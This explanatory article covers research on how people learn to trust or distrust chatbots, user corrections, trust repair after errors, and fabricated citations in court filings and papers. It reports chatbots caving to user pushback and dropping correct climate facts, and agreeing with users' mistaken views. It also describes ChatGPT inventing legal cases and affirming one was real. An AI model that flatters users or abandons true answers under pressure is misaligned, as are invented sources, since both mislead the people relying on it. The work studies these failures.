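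People without feedback still resisted many of the chatbot's errors. In the third experiment's conversations, when they disagreed with the chatbot on one of the first four questions, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet they trusted it just as much on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. In the benchmark's terms, a suspected error doesn't add to f until someone confirms it.

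The experiments are a harsh test in some ways. GPT-4.5 was instructed to persuade people of falsehoods, the students earned nothing for being right, and everything happened in five short conversations. Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to mislead and are wrong far less often, which makes them safer to follow but gives users few failures to learn from.

### Judging an adviser without feedback

Other experiments suggest that people can recognise a good adviser without learning the right answers. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which had more. They then heard a recorded adviser and could revise their answer. Two of the four advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. In each pair, one adviser said "I'm sure" only when she was right,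 while the other's confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

Half the volunteers heard a tone when their final answer was wrong. The other half received no feedback on individual answers, yet they were swayed more by advisers who were more accurate and by those whose confidence tracked their accuracy. Their stated trust showed the same pattern less clearly, just short of statistical significance, so their reliance on advisers was a better guide to what they had learned than their ratings. The reverse was true in Jones and colleagues' second experiment, where students without feedback rated the always-right chatbot somewhat more accurate but followed all three chatbots equally.

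Pescetelli and Yeung explain the result by agreement. If a person is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree on a two-choice question with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

The volunteers were right about 70% of the time, so they would agree with the better advisers on 62% of trials and with the worse ones on 54%. That difference is small, but they had hundreds of trials to notice it. They could also tell the advisers apart more easily by giving more weight to agreement on answers they felt sure about, since those were more likely to be right.

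If a person is right only half the time, the formula gives 50% agreement for every adviser, good or bad. Jones and colleagues designed their experiments this way, so that people were wrong on half of the first four questions and the adviser disagreed with them on exactly half. Weighting by confidence could not help either, because the researchers had picked answers that people were sure of, whether right or wrong. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may have blocked the method that worked for the dots.

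The two sets of results are therefore compatible. People can judge an adviser without feedback if their own judgment is better than chance and they tend to be more confident when they are right. Someone using a chatbot in their own field may meet both conditions, but someone asking about an unfamiliar subject often meets neither.

Agreement can also mislead people who know a little about a subject. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that anyone who judges advisers by agreement will overrate those who share their mistakes. A reader who believes a popular myth will trust a chatbot more for repeating it.

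Jones and colleagues discuss an older study in which people guessed the dates of historical events and learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. An adviser who dated the US constitution to 1450 would have revealed their ignorance. Chatbots' wrong answers are less often this obvious, because they tend to be plausible and come with an argument.

### Programmers after an hour and after ten days

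Programmers get plenty of feedback, since faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 computer science students as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. The students answered a survey before and after a class of about an hour on how Copilot works, and again after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

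| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Before | After the class | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust Copilot overall | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| I know how it will behave next time | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |

Students' average trust in Copilot rose only slightly, and the rises were not statistically significant, but many individual students' trust changed. After the class, 49% of students said that their trust had risen and 17% that it had fallen. After the project, 39% reported a rise and 37% a fall. Of the students whose trust had risen after the class, 40% reported a fall after the project. Students whose trust rose during the project most often mentioned correct code. Those whose trust fell mentioned incorrect code as often as they mentioned the need for a competent programmer to do what Copilot could not.

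People should respond this way if Copilot served some of them well and others badly. But Shah and colleagues did not measure how often Copilot was right for each student, so the study can't show whether anyone's trust became more accurate. The study also had no comparison group of students who didn't take the class.

The biggest change was in how well students thought they could predict Copilot's behaviour. Most of it came from the class, before the project had given them much experience. The instructor had explained how such models produce text and pointed out wrong output during the demonstration. If the students really could predict Copilot's behaviour better, that may be more useful than a better estimate of its overall accuracy, because they would know which answers to check.

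In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) notes that most studies of how people rely on AI advice last for a single session. One exception is a field study of logistics professionals, whose trust in an AI planning system grew over time even though they knew it made mistakes.

### When feedback comes late or never

The students working with Copilot could test its code by running it. Many other users have no comparable test, and Jones and colleagues argue that prompt, clear feedback may be the exception in ordinary life. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take months to appear, and even then a rejected job application doesn't show whether the advice behind it was bad. Many questions about history, politics or relationships never get a decisive answer.

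According to the benchmark, a user who gets no feedback should keep their initial belief, because c and f both stay at zero. Late feedback helps only a little. If each result takes six months to arrive, someone who asks one such question a week will have acted on about 26 answers before learning whether the first was right.

In those subjects, trust depends almost entirely on the starting belief, which comes partly from unrelated tasks. Biswas and colleagues found that people who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with one about 3 points higher. Someone who left a task believing the system was right 90% of the time would start the next about 18 points more trusting than someone who had left believing 30%. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, because all three tasks involved the same system, and people could reasonably use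 its performance on one to judge how it would do on the others.

Carrying trust from one subject to another becomes a problem when a chatbot's accuracy differs between subjects where users get feedback and subjects where they don't. A user who finds that a chatbot writes excellent code may trust its answers about medieval law just as much. The chatbot may well be better at code, since code is easier for its developers to check too.

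Something similar may explain an odd result in the Edinburgh survey. Students trusted ChatGPT less for citing references than for most other tasks, yet their trust in its references was the best predictor of their trust in it overall. Bouyzourn and Birch see this as a sign of automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of what a machine produces. But references are among the few things in an essay that a student can easily check, so students may judge the rest by them. One postgraduate they interviewed had begun to trust ChatGPT for finding information, then looked up its references, found that they didn't exist and stopped trusting it with anything complex.

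Partial feedback can be worse than none. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, and a user catches a quarter of the errors and assumes the other answers are right. Over 100 answers, the user counts 95 successes and 5 failures. With p₀ = 0.9 and S = 10, their belief rises from 0.90 to about 0.95, while the true figure is 0.80. More experience makes them more certain of the wrong figure, because with error rate p and catch rate q, their belief settles at 1 − pq instead of 1 − p. Partial feedback can also make people trust a chatbot too little. A manager who hears about its answers only when they cause trouble will count the failures and miss most of the successes.

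Users can get some feedback by asking a chatbot questions they already know the answers to. Quick feedback seems to help, as it did for the people who received pay and feedback on Shaw and Nave's puzzles. But the facts people think of for such a test tend to be well known, and a chatbot could name capital cities correctly and still be unreliable about a minor treaty. A fairer test uses obscure facts the user happens to know, such as the findings of a little-read paper they wrote.

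## Correcting the chatbot and repairing trust

A user who catches a chatbot citing a paper that doesn't exist can close the window or point out the error. The chatbot may then try to fix its answer, but the second answer may be wrong too. Either way, the user has to decide how much to trust the chatbot next time.

### How often users object

Users usually don't tell a chatbot when its answer is bad. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 English conversations from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. It labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure, counting answers that missed the user's aim as well as false statements. The user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong in 79% of the failures and a clear sign in 12%. The other 9% were mixed.

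Users who stay silent may still have noticed the problem. In 63% of the conversations the user sent a single message, and some of those people may have spotted the error and gone elsewhere. In longer conversations, users stayed silent about 50% of the failures. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message questions. These models failed much less often, and most of their failures were again invisible. But no users replied to the new answers, so this test can't show how often today's users object.

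Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. They sorted users' complaints into four kinds:

- rephrasing the request
- pointing out that the answer is wrong
- pointing out that it is wrong and explaining how to fix it
- asking for information that the answer left out.

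More than half of users' messages in the later parts of conversations contained feedback, and praise was rare. But negative feedback included requests such as labeling a chart's axis, so the figure measures dissatisfaction more than detected errors. In Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model classified only 48% of such complaints as raising a point that would matter to everyone asking the same question. The rest were more like a user's request for a vegan recipe after getting one for pasta.

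Few explicit corrections concern invented facts. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,000 sessions with AI agents and found that users asked for corrections in 38.7% of those with more than one user message. About 7,000 of the corrections concerned context the agent had lost track of, and about 2,100 concerned a wrong approach. Only 316, less than 3% of those classified, concerned hallucinations. This may be because agents rarely invent things in this kind of work, or because users rarely notice.

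### Objecting to disagreement more than to error

User objections help find errors only if users object more often when the chatbot is wrong. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested this on 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the user stated a view and the chatbot clearly agreed or disagreed with it. One model judged whether the user's next message disputed the chatbot's reply and whether the chatbot's position was correct. For comparison, another OpenAI model played the user and wrote its own next message.

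| Share who objected | Chatbot judged right | Chatbot judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real users, after the chatbot disagreed | 19% | 24% |
| Real users, after it agreed | 7% | 12% |
| Simulated users, after it disagreed | 21% | 49% |
| Simulated users, after it agreed | 16% | 58% |

Real users reacted mainly when the chatbot disagreed with them, and simulated users mainly when it made an error. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulated user corrected it.

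When the chatbot endorsed a mistaken view, 88% of the real users who replied did not object, as expected, since the answer matched what they already believed. The percentages also imply that about 70% of real users' objections were to positions the judging model rated as right.

The finding that correctness matters little is less secure than the one about disagreement. Huang had a second model relabel 144 of the chatbot's disagreements. By those labels, real users objected to 14% of its correct positions and 27% of its wrong ones. The two models' labels often conflicted, and mislabelling tends to hide a real difference. The conversations also contain unusually clear disagreements. In a random sample of 50 disagreements, only 8–10% drew an objection.

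### Whether the second answer is better

In the LMSYS conversations, a scoring program scored the chatbot's reply after a complaint higher than its first reply 58% of the time when the scoring took the complaint into account, and 25% of the time when it was based only on the original question. The second reply may often have addressed the complaint but left out the rest of the answer. Liu and colleagues studied older models, so these figures are a poor guide to current ones.

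Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much an objection helps newer models improve an answer by comparing their revisions with and without it. Half of the comparison used real complaints from conversation logs. For the other half, they had a model plant errors in good answers to difficult questions. One error removed a condition from a database command, so that the command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones.

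| Share of problems fixed | Without the objection | With the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Gemini fixed most problems when asked only to improve the answer, while the smaller Qwen model depended much more on the user. The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints, where "fixed" means that another model judged that the new answer had dealt with the complaint. Human checks agreed with that model only modestly better than chance, and a chatbot that gave in to a mistaken complaint could also count as having fixed the problem.

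Models that judge answers can also miss a successful correction. For real complaints that Gemini resolved only when it saw the user's message, a judging model preferred the corrected answer 34% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that this is why earlier work, including that of Liu and colleagues, found that user feedback helped little.

A correction may also fail to last. Chat systems usually send the whole conversation back to the model with each new message, so the wrong answer stays beside the correction and can influence later replies. Barry and Hines (2026), in *Mutable Transcripts*, built a chatbot that lets users rewrite the history, for example by changing the year in an earlier question and updating every answer that depended on it. The 17 participants, 15 of whom worked in technology, tried the chatbot with and without this feature. On average, they found the editable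 version clearer and were more confident that it would follow their corrections. The researchers did not measure how often old errors returned in an ordinary chat. Users can avoid the problem by starting a new conversation with the corrected fact.

### Giving way when the first answer was right

Chatbots that readily accept corrections may also accept false ones. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned correct answers, and some denied that carbon dioxide is mainly responsible for climate change.

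Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. Together, these figures suggest that simple disagreement overturned roughly a quarter of the models' correct answers. Heath (2026) writes in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that every model gave up on correct answers after repeated prompting, but accuracy fell too little for this to have happened on every question.

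A chatbot's reversal is therefore weak evidence that its first answer was wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a user asks "are you sure?" about all of them. If the chatbot reverses 90% of its wrong answers and 25% of its right ones, it changes 45 wrong answers and about 240 right ones, so only about 16% of the reversals correct an error. If the user instead challenges only suspicious answers, half of which are wrong, about 78% of the reversals correct an error.

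The 90% is an assumption, because the climate test challenged only right answers, so it can't show how readily the models drop wrong ones. But the example shows why a reversal shouldn't count as detecting an error.

### Trust after confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to measure how errors affect trust. Players saw 60 invented questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI system and the system's stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the result.

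In one experiment, players bet on answers from a system that was normally right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. One group saw only normal answers. Another saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones. The five confident errors lowered the average bet to 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the first group. Players who saw the errors also judged only 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89% in the first group. Five right answers given with low confidence did less damage.

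In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet, to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgments, to question 40 | Correct judgments, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
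| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five or more errors, players regained much of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their bets hardly recovered. A single error had no statistically clear effect on bets. When only the mathematics or only the trivia questions included confident errors, bets fell on both kinds, though less on the kind without them.

Some of this lasting caution was reasonable. Just after the five errors, a typical player had seen about three right answers and two or three wrong ones among those with a stated confidence between 70% and 85%. By the end, the player had seen about 14 right answers in that range and still only two or three wrong ones. Someone keeping track should have been doubtful at first and regained most of their confidence later, but the average bets after five errors do not show that recovery.

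Bets are an imperfect measure of trust, because players bet on their own judgment and could win by correctly rejecting an answer. A low bet might mean that a player doubted their own judgment of the system. Players also learned within seconds whether the answer was right. Jones and colleagues later found that a chatbot's earlier errors made no detectable difference to people who never learned the right answers, so the players' loss of trust probably depends on such feedback.

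### Letting the chatbot correct itself

The betting game did not test how a system could regain trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with Drew, a sociable chatbot that made small talk and then made a false statement about food or sleep, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The participants later received a correction from Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

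| Correction from | Fall in false belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Web page | 2.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

On seven-point scales, the three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally, but people rated Drew, the chatbot, more highly when it corrected itself. Several took the correction as a sign of honesty. In the other groups, some people began to view Drew's earlier friendliness negatively, and one suspected that it had been a cover for lying.

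In Sen and Lee's experiment, participants rated Drew as more credible when it corrected itself than when someone else corrected it. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserved Drew's credibility, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Participants rated credibility only at the end, and no group saw an error-free Drew, so the results can't show how much the error reduced trust or how much the correction restored it. The main comparisons also appear to cover only 102 of the 120 participants.

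Drew pointed out the error without waiting for a complaint, and the correction was accurate. A chatbot that changes its answer only when a user objects gives much weaker evidence that it can find its own mistakes, especially if it would have changed a correct answer just as readily.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

A chatbot can also simply apologize for an error. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) had people compare rote, empathic and explanatory apologies for factual errors, fabrications and biased answers. Such comparisons measure which apology people prefer, but not whether they then rely on the chatbot when they should.

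Much of the evidence on repairing trust comes from studies of robots. According to a survey of earlier work in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), explaining a failure can restore trust, especially if the explanation is specific or comes with an apology. A promise is riskier, because people lost more trust in a robot that promised to improve and then failed again than in one that had not responded to its first failure. People also trusted a robot more when it tried to repair the problem, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing.

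Sen and Lee cite similar findings about repeated failures. No apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust on its own, but trust rose above its starting level when people were shown that the system had improved. Chatbots may differ from robots, since a false date is often harder to notice than a dropped object.

| Response | Effect on trust | Evidence about the next answer |
|---|---|---|
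| Apology | Helps most when joined to an explanation | None, since a chatbot may apologise for a right answer |
| Explanation | Restores some trust, especially if specific | Useful if it is true and identifies questions to avoid |
| Promise | Backfires if the failure recurs | Little until the chatbot has kept it |
| Self-correction | Better than correction by others after one error | Some, if the chatbot finds other errors too |
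| Demonstrated improvement | Can raise trust above its starting level | Strong, if the tests resemble the user's questions |

The last column is a judgment about what each response can reveal, which the experiments did not measure. A chatbot's explanation of its error needs particular care because the chatbot generates it the same way as any other answer. For example, a chatbot that blames an outdated source for an invented quotation may be inventing the source as well.

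### When the apology is good and the next answer is wrong

After a chatbot makes an error, a user's belief in its reliability can recover even if its later answers are no more accurate. Its accuracy can also improve without restoring the user's trust.

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, but a user thinks it is wrong only 10% of the time. After catching an error, the user should raise that estimate to 18%. If checking answers is worth the effort whenever the chance of an error is above 15%, the user should now start checking. But the chatbot's apology is so reassuring that the user's estimate returns to 10%, and the user carries on without checking. Over the next 100 answers, checks that catch 90% of errors would have found 18 of the 20 wrong ones.

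If a chatbot's apology persuades a user to stop checking its answers, its errors become harder to detect, even though the chatbot is no less accurate. The user's mistaken trust also persists, because someone who doesn't check sees few of the failures that would lower it. If the user catches another error and the chatbot apologizes just as well, the user should count two failures and ignore both apologies.

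Drew's participants inferred from a single correction that Drew was learning. One wrote that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". The researchers had planned both the error and its correction, so the exchange was no evidence that Drew would learn. In an ordinary chat, a correction can influence later replies because it stays in the conversation history, but it doesn't change the model itself.

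Accuracy can also improve while trust stays low. For example, after a chatbot sends hikers to a closed ropeway, the company might connect it to live timetables. A hiker who has stopped using the chatbot won't find out and will keep rejecting travel advice that is now correct. An apology wouldn't help this user, who needs to see the new answers checked against the timetable.

### When trust should not fully return

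Under the earlier formula for updating trust, a user who expects a chatbot to be right with probability p₀ needs p₀ / (1 − p₀) right answers to make up for one failure. At 90% trust that is nine right answers, and at 99% it is 99. A highly trusted chatbot should therefore regain trust slowly, even if users judge it without bias.

Only answers that the user has confirmed count towards rebuilding trust, so a month with no obvious mistakes is little reason to restore it if nobody checked the answers. Full recovery would also be a mistake if the original trust was too high because it came from an advertisement or from easy questions. In that case the user has learned from the error to trust the chatbot less, and an apology that restores the old trust undoes this.

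Trust can reasonably recover faster if someone has found the cause of the error, removed it and tested the result. A new model may make old failures less relevant, although it may introduce others. Trust should recover only in the areas that were repaired. For example, correcting a chatbot's ropeway timetables is a reason to trust its answers about ropeways more, but not its answers about medicine.

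Sen and Lee cite an experiment in which people thought agents that corrected their own mistakes were more capable than agents that made none. A correction does show that an agent can catch at least one of its errors, which a flawless conversation can't show. But if two agents are otherwise alike, the one that makes fewer mistakes is the better source.

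## How courts and scientific publishers catch fabricated citations

When a user copies a chatbot's invented source into a court filing or scientific paper, the error reaches other readers, and correcting the chatbot won't help them. These fabricated citations are easier to study than most errors that chatbots state confidently, because anyone with a good database can check whether a case or paper exists. How soon someone catches them depends largely on whether anyone involved gains by checking.

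### Who gains by looking

In the earlier checking rule, L was the loss a user avoids by catching an error. When people check someone else's document, L is what they gain by exposing an error.

A lawyer who finds a fabricated case in an opponent's filing can gain a great deal, because it weakens the other side's argument and gives the judge a reason to doubt the rest of the filing. The lawyer usually has to read the cited cases anyway to answer them, so looking each one up takes little extra work. Sometimes the lawyer's firm also receives money. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) describes an Illinois law firm and one of its partners who had to pay a combined $59,500 to the opposing firm that found their fake citations.

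A peer reviewer, an expert who assesses a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, gains almost nothing from checking its references. Spending a minute on each of 50 references would take most of an hour, and the work is usually unpaid and anonymous. Finding a false reference in the background section might not change the reviewer's verdict, because the experiment could still be sound. There is also no opposing party who would benefit if the paper failed.

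### Mata v. Avianca

The first prominent court case of this kind was an injury claim that Roberto Mata brought against the airline Avianca in a federal court in New York. His lawyers answered a motion to dismiss by citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The following dates, all in 2023, are from the court record.

| Date | Event | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Mata's lawyers file the document with the invented cases | 0 |
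| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers reply that they can't find most of the cases | 14 |
| 11 April | The judge orders Mata's lawyers to supply copies | 41 |
| 25 April | They file texts that ChatGPT had written | 55 |
| 4 May | The judge writes that six of the cases appear to be bogus | 64 |
| 22 June | The judge fines the lawyers and their firm $5,000 | 113 |

Within two weeks, Avianca's lawyers strongly doubted that the cases were real, but a failed search doesn't quite prove that a case is fictional, because databases have gaps. The court needed another seven weeks to establish that the cases were fabricated, mostly because Mata's lawyers stood by them. One of those lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* was a real case, and it had answered that it was.

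The judge attached the text of *Varghese* to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then copied in the fake opinion and turned its citations into links to other fake cases. Within days they had replaced the text with an image. Three years later, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, and it did so as an example of the danger.

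### What the court database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, began collecting similar cases in April 2025. His database had 2,334 of them by 23 November 2026, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database is limited to decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, though it also includes some in which AI use was only alleged. It omits false cases that nobody noticed and those that an opponent spotted shortly before the two sides settled. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* uses a looser rule and includes suspected and disputed errors among its 100 entries, so the two totals aren't comparable.

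Charlotin's total grew quickly. Willison (2025) counted 116 cases in May 2025, and Bloomberg Government reported 712 that December. But the number of new cases seems to have fallen in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools.

Some of the fall may reflect a delay in counting. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, yet the database held only 712 at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, Charlotin found about 230 of the older cases after 2025 ended. The counts for the latest quarters would then keep growing too, perhaps by enough to remove the apparent decline from the first quarter to the third.

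Evidence on how often models invent citations is mixed. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1, from 2025, did worse than GPT-4o, with a hallucination rate of 6.57%. More recently, Stanford researchers found that the newest models hardly ever invent references, according to a Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Both findings could be true if many litigants use free or older models.

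### Who finds the false cases

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn studied 114 American cases from Charlotin's database in which a lawyer had filed the errors. Opposing lawyers, the court or both found them, but she doesn't say how many cases fell into each group. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers often find such errors and judges sometimes do, but it doesn't give numbers either.

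Both opposing parties and judges have caught fabrications. In Utah, the opposing side showed that a case called *Royer v. Nelson* existed only in ChatGPT's output. In Israel, a judge looked up a quotation attributed to one of her own judgments and found that the judgment neither contained those words nor dealt with that legal question. She knew the source well because she had written it, as Illingworth did when he read a false summary of his own paper.

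Opponents' incentive to check each other's citations offers less protection when neither side has a lawyer, because the judge or court staff may then be the only people able to check. People representing themselves account for about 60% of the American cases in the database, by UNC Law Library's count, and 64% of Lee's British entries. Judges have little time to check citations. Lee Dunst, a New York judge, found five non-existent cases in one motion and complained that he had to study the law on AI misconduct instead of settling a routine procedural question.

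Of the law firms in Pfefferkorn's study, 90% had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. She suggests that overworked lawyers with little support are more tempted to use AI tools. Large firms may also catch more of their errors before filing. But small firms handle a great many American lawsuits, and we can't tell whether they are more careless without knowing their share of all filings.

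### Penalties and deterrence

Penalties have risen. In April 2025, Dunst wrote that they tended to range from $1,500 to $5,000. In December 2025, a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500, partly for not being candid about the fake cases. In June 2026, a Canadian lawyer had to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs, the highest such amount in Canada, according to an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

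Courts also use other sanctions. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar, which can discipline him (Law360, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*). A federal judge in Massachusetts removed another lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). People without lawyers often get only a warning.

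These measures may do little to deter fabricated citations. Willison had hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but the database gained 20 cases in May 2025 alone. Five of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, including one who appeared in four within 30 days. Masnick, who writes for the blog Techdirt, describes lawyers who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more of them. In February 2025 an Indiana judge wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct" and recommended a $15,000 penalty, but the court eventually imposed $6,000.

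These examples include only people whom sanctions failed to deter. A lawyer who read about *Mata* and began checking citations does not appear in the database. The number of cases also rose as far more people began using chatbots, so the rate per AI-assisted filing could have fallen.

A rough calculation suggests that fines alone are a weak tool. Suppose checking a brief costs $300 in time, 2% of unchecked briefs contain a fabricated case, and courts catch half of those. A lawyer weighing only these costs would check only if the fine were above $30,000. If software cut the cost of checking to $3, a fine above $300 would be enough. Most lawyers have much more to lose than the fine, including the case and their reputation, but cheaper checks may still achieve more than heavier penalties. Other people's fines can deter someone who goes to court once in a lifetime only if that person hears about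 them.

### From missing cases to misread ones

A non-existent case is the easiest kind of false citation to expose. To test software on harder kinds, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted five types of error in excerpts from real appeal briefs written between 2012 and 2021, before language models were in common use. They added other errors from an existing collection of legal claims written by such models, then had GPT-5 check the citations while searching legal databases and the web. The table orders the errors by what a human checker would need to catch them.

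| Error | What the checker needs | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A database search | 100% |
| The reference leads to a different case from the one named | A search and a comparison of names | 97.1% |
| The page number is wrong | The officially numbered text | 18.2% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | The full text | 82.6% |
| The case is real but doesn't support the claim | The full text and an understanding of it | 84.0% |

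The order of difficulty is different for software. GPT-5 did worst on page numbers because free databases often omit the official page numbering. A person with the printed volume could check a page number in a minute.

GPT-5's 84% catch rate for unsupported claims is encouraging, but the rate may be lower on real filings because the test errors were planted and had known answers. When a lawyer slightly overstates a ruling, other lawyers could disagree about whether the ruling supports the claim, and a checker has nothing to look up that would settle it. The published figures also include only catch rates, so they don't show how many sound citations GPT-5 wrongly flagged.

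### Fabricated references in accepted papers

NeurIPS, a leading artificial intelligence conference, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025 after three to five experts reviewed each one. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of them and confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 citations by their main flaw and judged how hard each type is to detect.

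| Main flaw | Citations | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled template, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | Trivial |
| Everything invented | 66 | Easy |
| Plausible title for a paper that doesn't exist | 1 | Medium |
| Real and false details mixed | 27 | Hard |
| Working link to a different paper | 4 | Very hard |

Ansari rated more than two thirds of these citations as trivial or easy to detect, including one whose authors were "John Smith and Jane Doe". Reviewers probably missed those because they never looked at them. This is a simpler explanation than Ansari's, which is that the citations got through because each combined several flaws that made it look genuine.

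GPTZero also found more than 50 hallucinations in papers under review at another AI conference, ICLR 2026. Some of those papers had scores of 8 out of 10. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports hallucinated references in nearly 300 papers at language processing conferences and suggests that reviewers with heavy workloads don't always have time to check references.

Reviewers may well have caught other fabricated citations, or rejected the papers that contained them for other reasons. Nobody counted those cases, so the figures from accepted papers can't show what share of fabricated citations peer review catches.

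In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report a higher rate of fabricated citations than GPTZero did. Their program, RefChecker, looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for any it can't find. In 2025, about 5% of papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two references that were probably hallucinated. GPTZero found at least one in about 1% of NeurIPS papers. Russinovich and colleagues also count real titles with substantially wrong author lists, and they call their cases "likely", whereas people confirmed each of GPTZero's 100 cases.

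### Two estimates for the scientific literature

Two much larger studies looked beyond computer science. The first, by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, appeared in the medical journal *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked 97.1 million references from about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The rise was steep, as Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports:

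| Year of publication | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| 2026, first seven weeks | 1 in 277 |

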